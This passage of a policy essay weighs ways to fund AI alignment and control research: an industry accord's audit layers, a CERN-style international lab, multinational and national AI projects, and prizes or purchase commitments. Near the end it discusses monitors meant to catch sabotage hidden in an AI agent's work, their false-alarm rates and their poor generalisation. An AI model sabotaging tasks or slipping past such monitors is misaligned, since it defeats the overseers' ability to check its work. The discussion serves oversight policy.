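2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies could choose auditors with very different standards. The accord's text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it "may make sense to codify" these steps in law later.

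None of the four layers commits anyone to paying for research, and the government promised no money. A company that keeps its promises will spend money on monitors and auditors, which is useful for control, and their findings could guide alignment researchers. But the company could comply in full without funding any alignment projects.

### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Governments, like companies, have a reason to let others pay for alignment and control research. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so if a British grant lowers the risk to everyone equally, more than 99% of those it protects live elsewhere. A treaty under which all countries contribute would help, and the usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay largely in proportion to national income, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires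 it to make its results generally available.

In a 2023 paper on international institutions for advanced AI, Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project" along these lines. Countries would jointly fund the laboratory's researchers and computing power, and everyone could use the results. It could offer a career to people who now have to choose between a company and a poorly equipped university. Ho and colleagues cautioned that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, and that it would need those companies to let it study the models.

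The comparison with CERN fails because an alignment laboratory has to study the most capable AI models. If companies won't provide them, the laboratory has to build its own and becomes another frontier developer. Physicists at CERN study particles that behave the same way everywhere, and no country gains much power by finding one first.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, about a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. A tenth of €30 billion would give alignment €1 billion a year, several times what specialist funds and companies were known to spend in 2023. The rest would mostly pay for the means to build highly capable AI.

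Politicians also use the comparison with CERN for projects that have little to do with alignment. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, she called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". It was meant to help European companies and scientists train large models.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere published a blueprint for multinational AI development in November 2025. It proposes that countries without the resources to match the United States and China on their own pool money, talent and computing power to develop advanced AI together. Such a group could write a minimum budget for alignment into its founding agreement and give researchers from every member country access to its models. Unlike a customer of an American company, the group could examine a frontier model's weights.

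But members who joined to avoid dependence on foreign AI would want a model that could compete with it. If the project fell six months behind, its governments would face pressure to move chips from alignment to capability. A pacing agreement would also have to cover one more developer. The treaty could bar the project from exceeding the most capable model elsewhere, so that it could study a frontier model without racing for the lead. It is unclear whether finance ministers would pay billions for a project that promises never to lead.

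In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more radical proposal that would avoid adding another competitor. A single international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium could then fund alignment without fear of falling behind. However, the plan needs nearly the same treaty as a halt, and if the ban failed, the consortium would be in a race with other developers.

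### One national project

A government could also merge its own companies' frontier AI work into one public project. Its money would then fund alignment research fairly directly, since the same board would control the chips, staff and budget, and could block any training run until the safety team had finished its work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a centralised American project and tries to build in such powers from the start, with a board that limits automated research.

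Merging would also give alignment researchers more time, because the merged project would have no American rivals close behind it. It could use most of the lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months, for alignment research.

A government could equally spend the money on extending its lead. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Once a government has justified a project by pointing to a rival, slowing down for safety looks like losing. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was clear to some of its scientists that Germany would not, but the work continued, and only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

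A national project would probably be secret. Its researchers might solve a problem that foreign developers still had and be forbidden to tell them how. Outsiders could not check the project's claims, so public funding would lose the independence that makes it attractive. The project would also give one government control of the most powerful AI, and aligning that AI with the government's wishes would not protect people from the government.

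### Prizes and purchase commitments

A government that doesn't want to choose projects or run a laboratory can pay for results instead. With a prize, it describes a problem and pays whoever solves it. With an advance purchase commitment, it promises to buy a product that meets a specification if someone develops one. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which gave manufacturers a reason to build factories for customers who could not pay much.

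Both methods leave the risk of failure with the researchers, so the reward has to be large. If an attempt costs *c* and has a probability *p* of winning, a team that cares only about money will enter only if the prize *M* satisfies

*p* × *M* > *c*

A prize must exceed $40 million to financially justify an attempt that costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of success. The team also has to raise the $2 million first, which rules out many universities and non-profits unless a grant covers part of the cost.

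The harder requirement is a test that people can agree on. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, paid $274,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge. Nobody solved the problem, so the judges rewarded proposals that seemed promising or raised new difficulties. Small prizes like this can draw newcomers into a field, but who wins depends on the judges' opinion, much as it does with grants.

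Large prizes suit well-characterised failures better. A government might promise to buy a monitor that catches at least 95% of the sabotage testers hide in an agent's work, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest tasks. But if one task in 10,000 involves sabotage, a monitor that just meets this standard will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, and people may stop reading them. The testers would also have to keep changing the hidden sabotage, because in the experiments at Anthropic, improvement on a single benchmark did not generalise.

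Government money can feed a race to build more capable AI, depending on what the government buys. DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid $4 million in 2025 to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The repairs help defenders, but a system that finds flaws well is also a step towards one that is better at hacking. A commitment to buy "safe AI agents" would encourage more capable AI on a larger scale, since the company with the most capable agent would have the best chance of winning the contract. If the government instead offered the same reward for a monitor that has a published design and works on any company's models, a developer could earn it without building a more capable agent.
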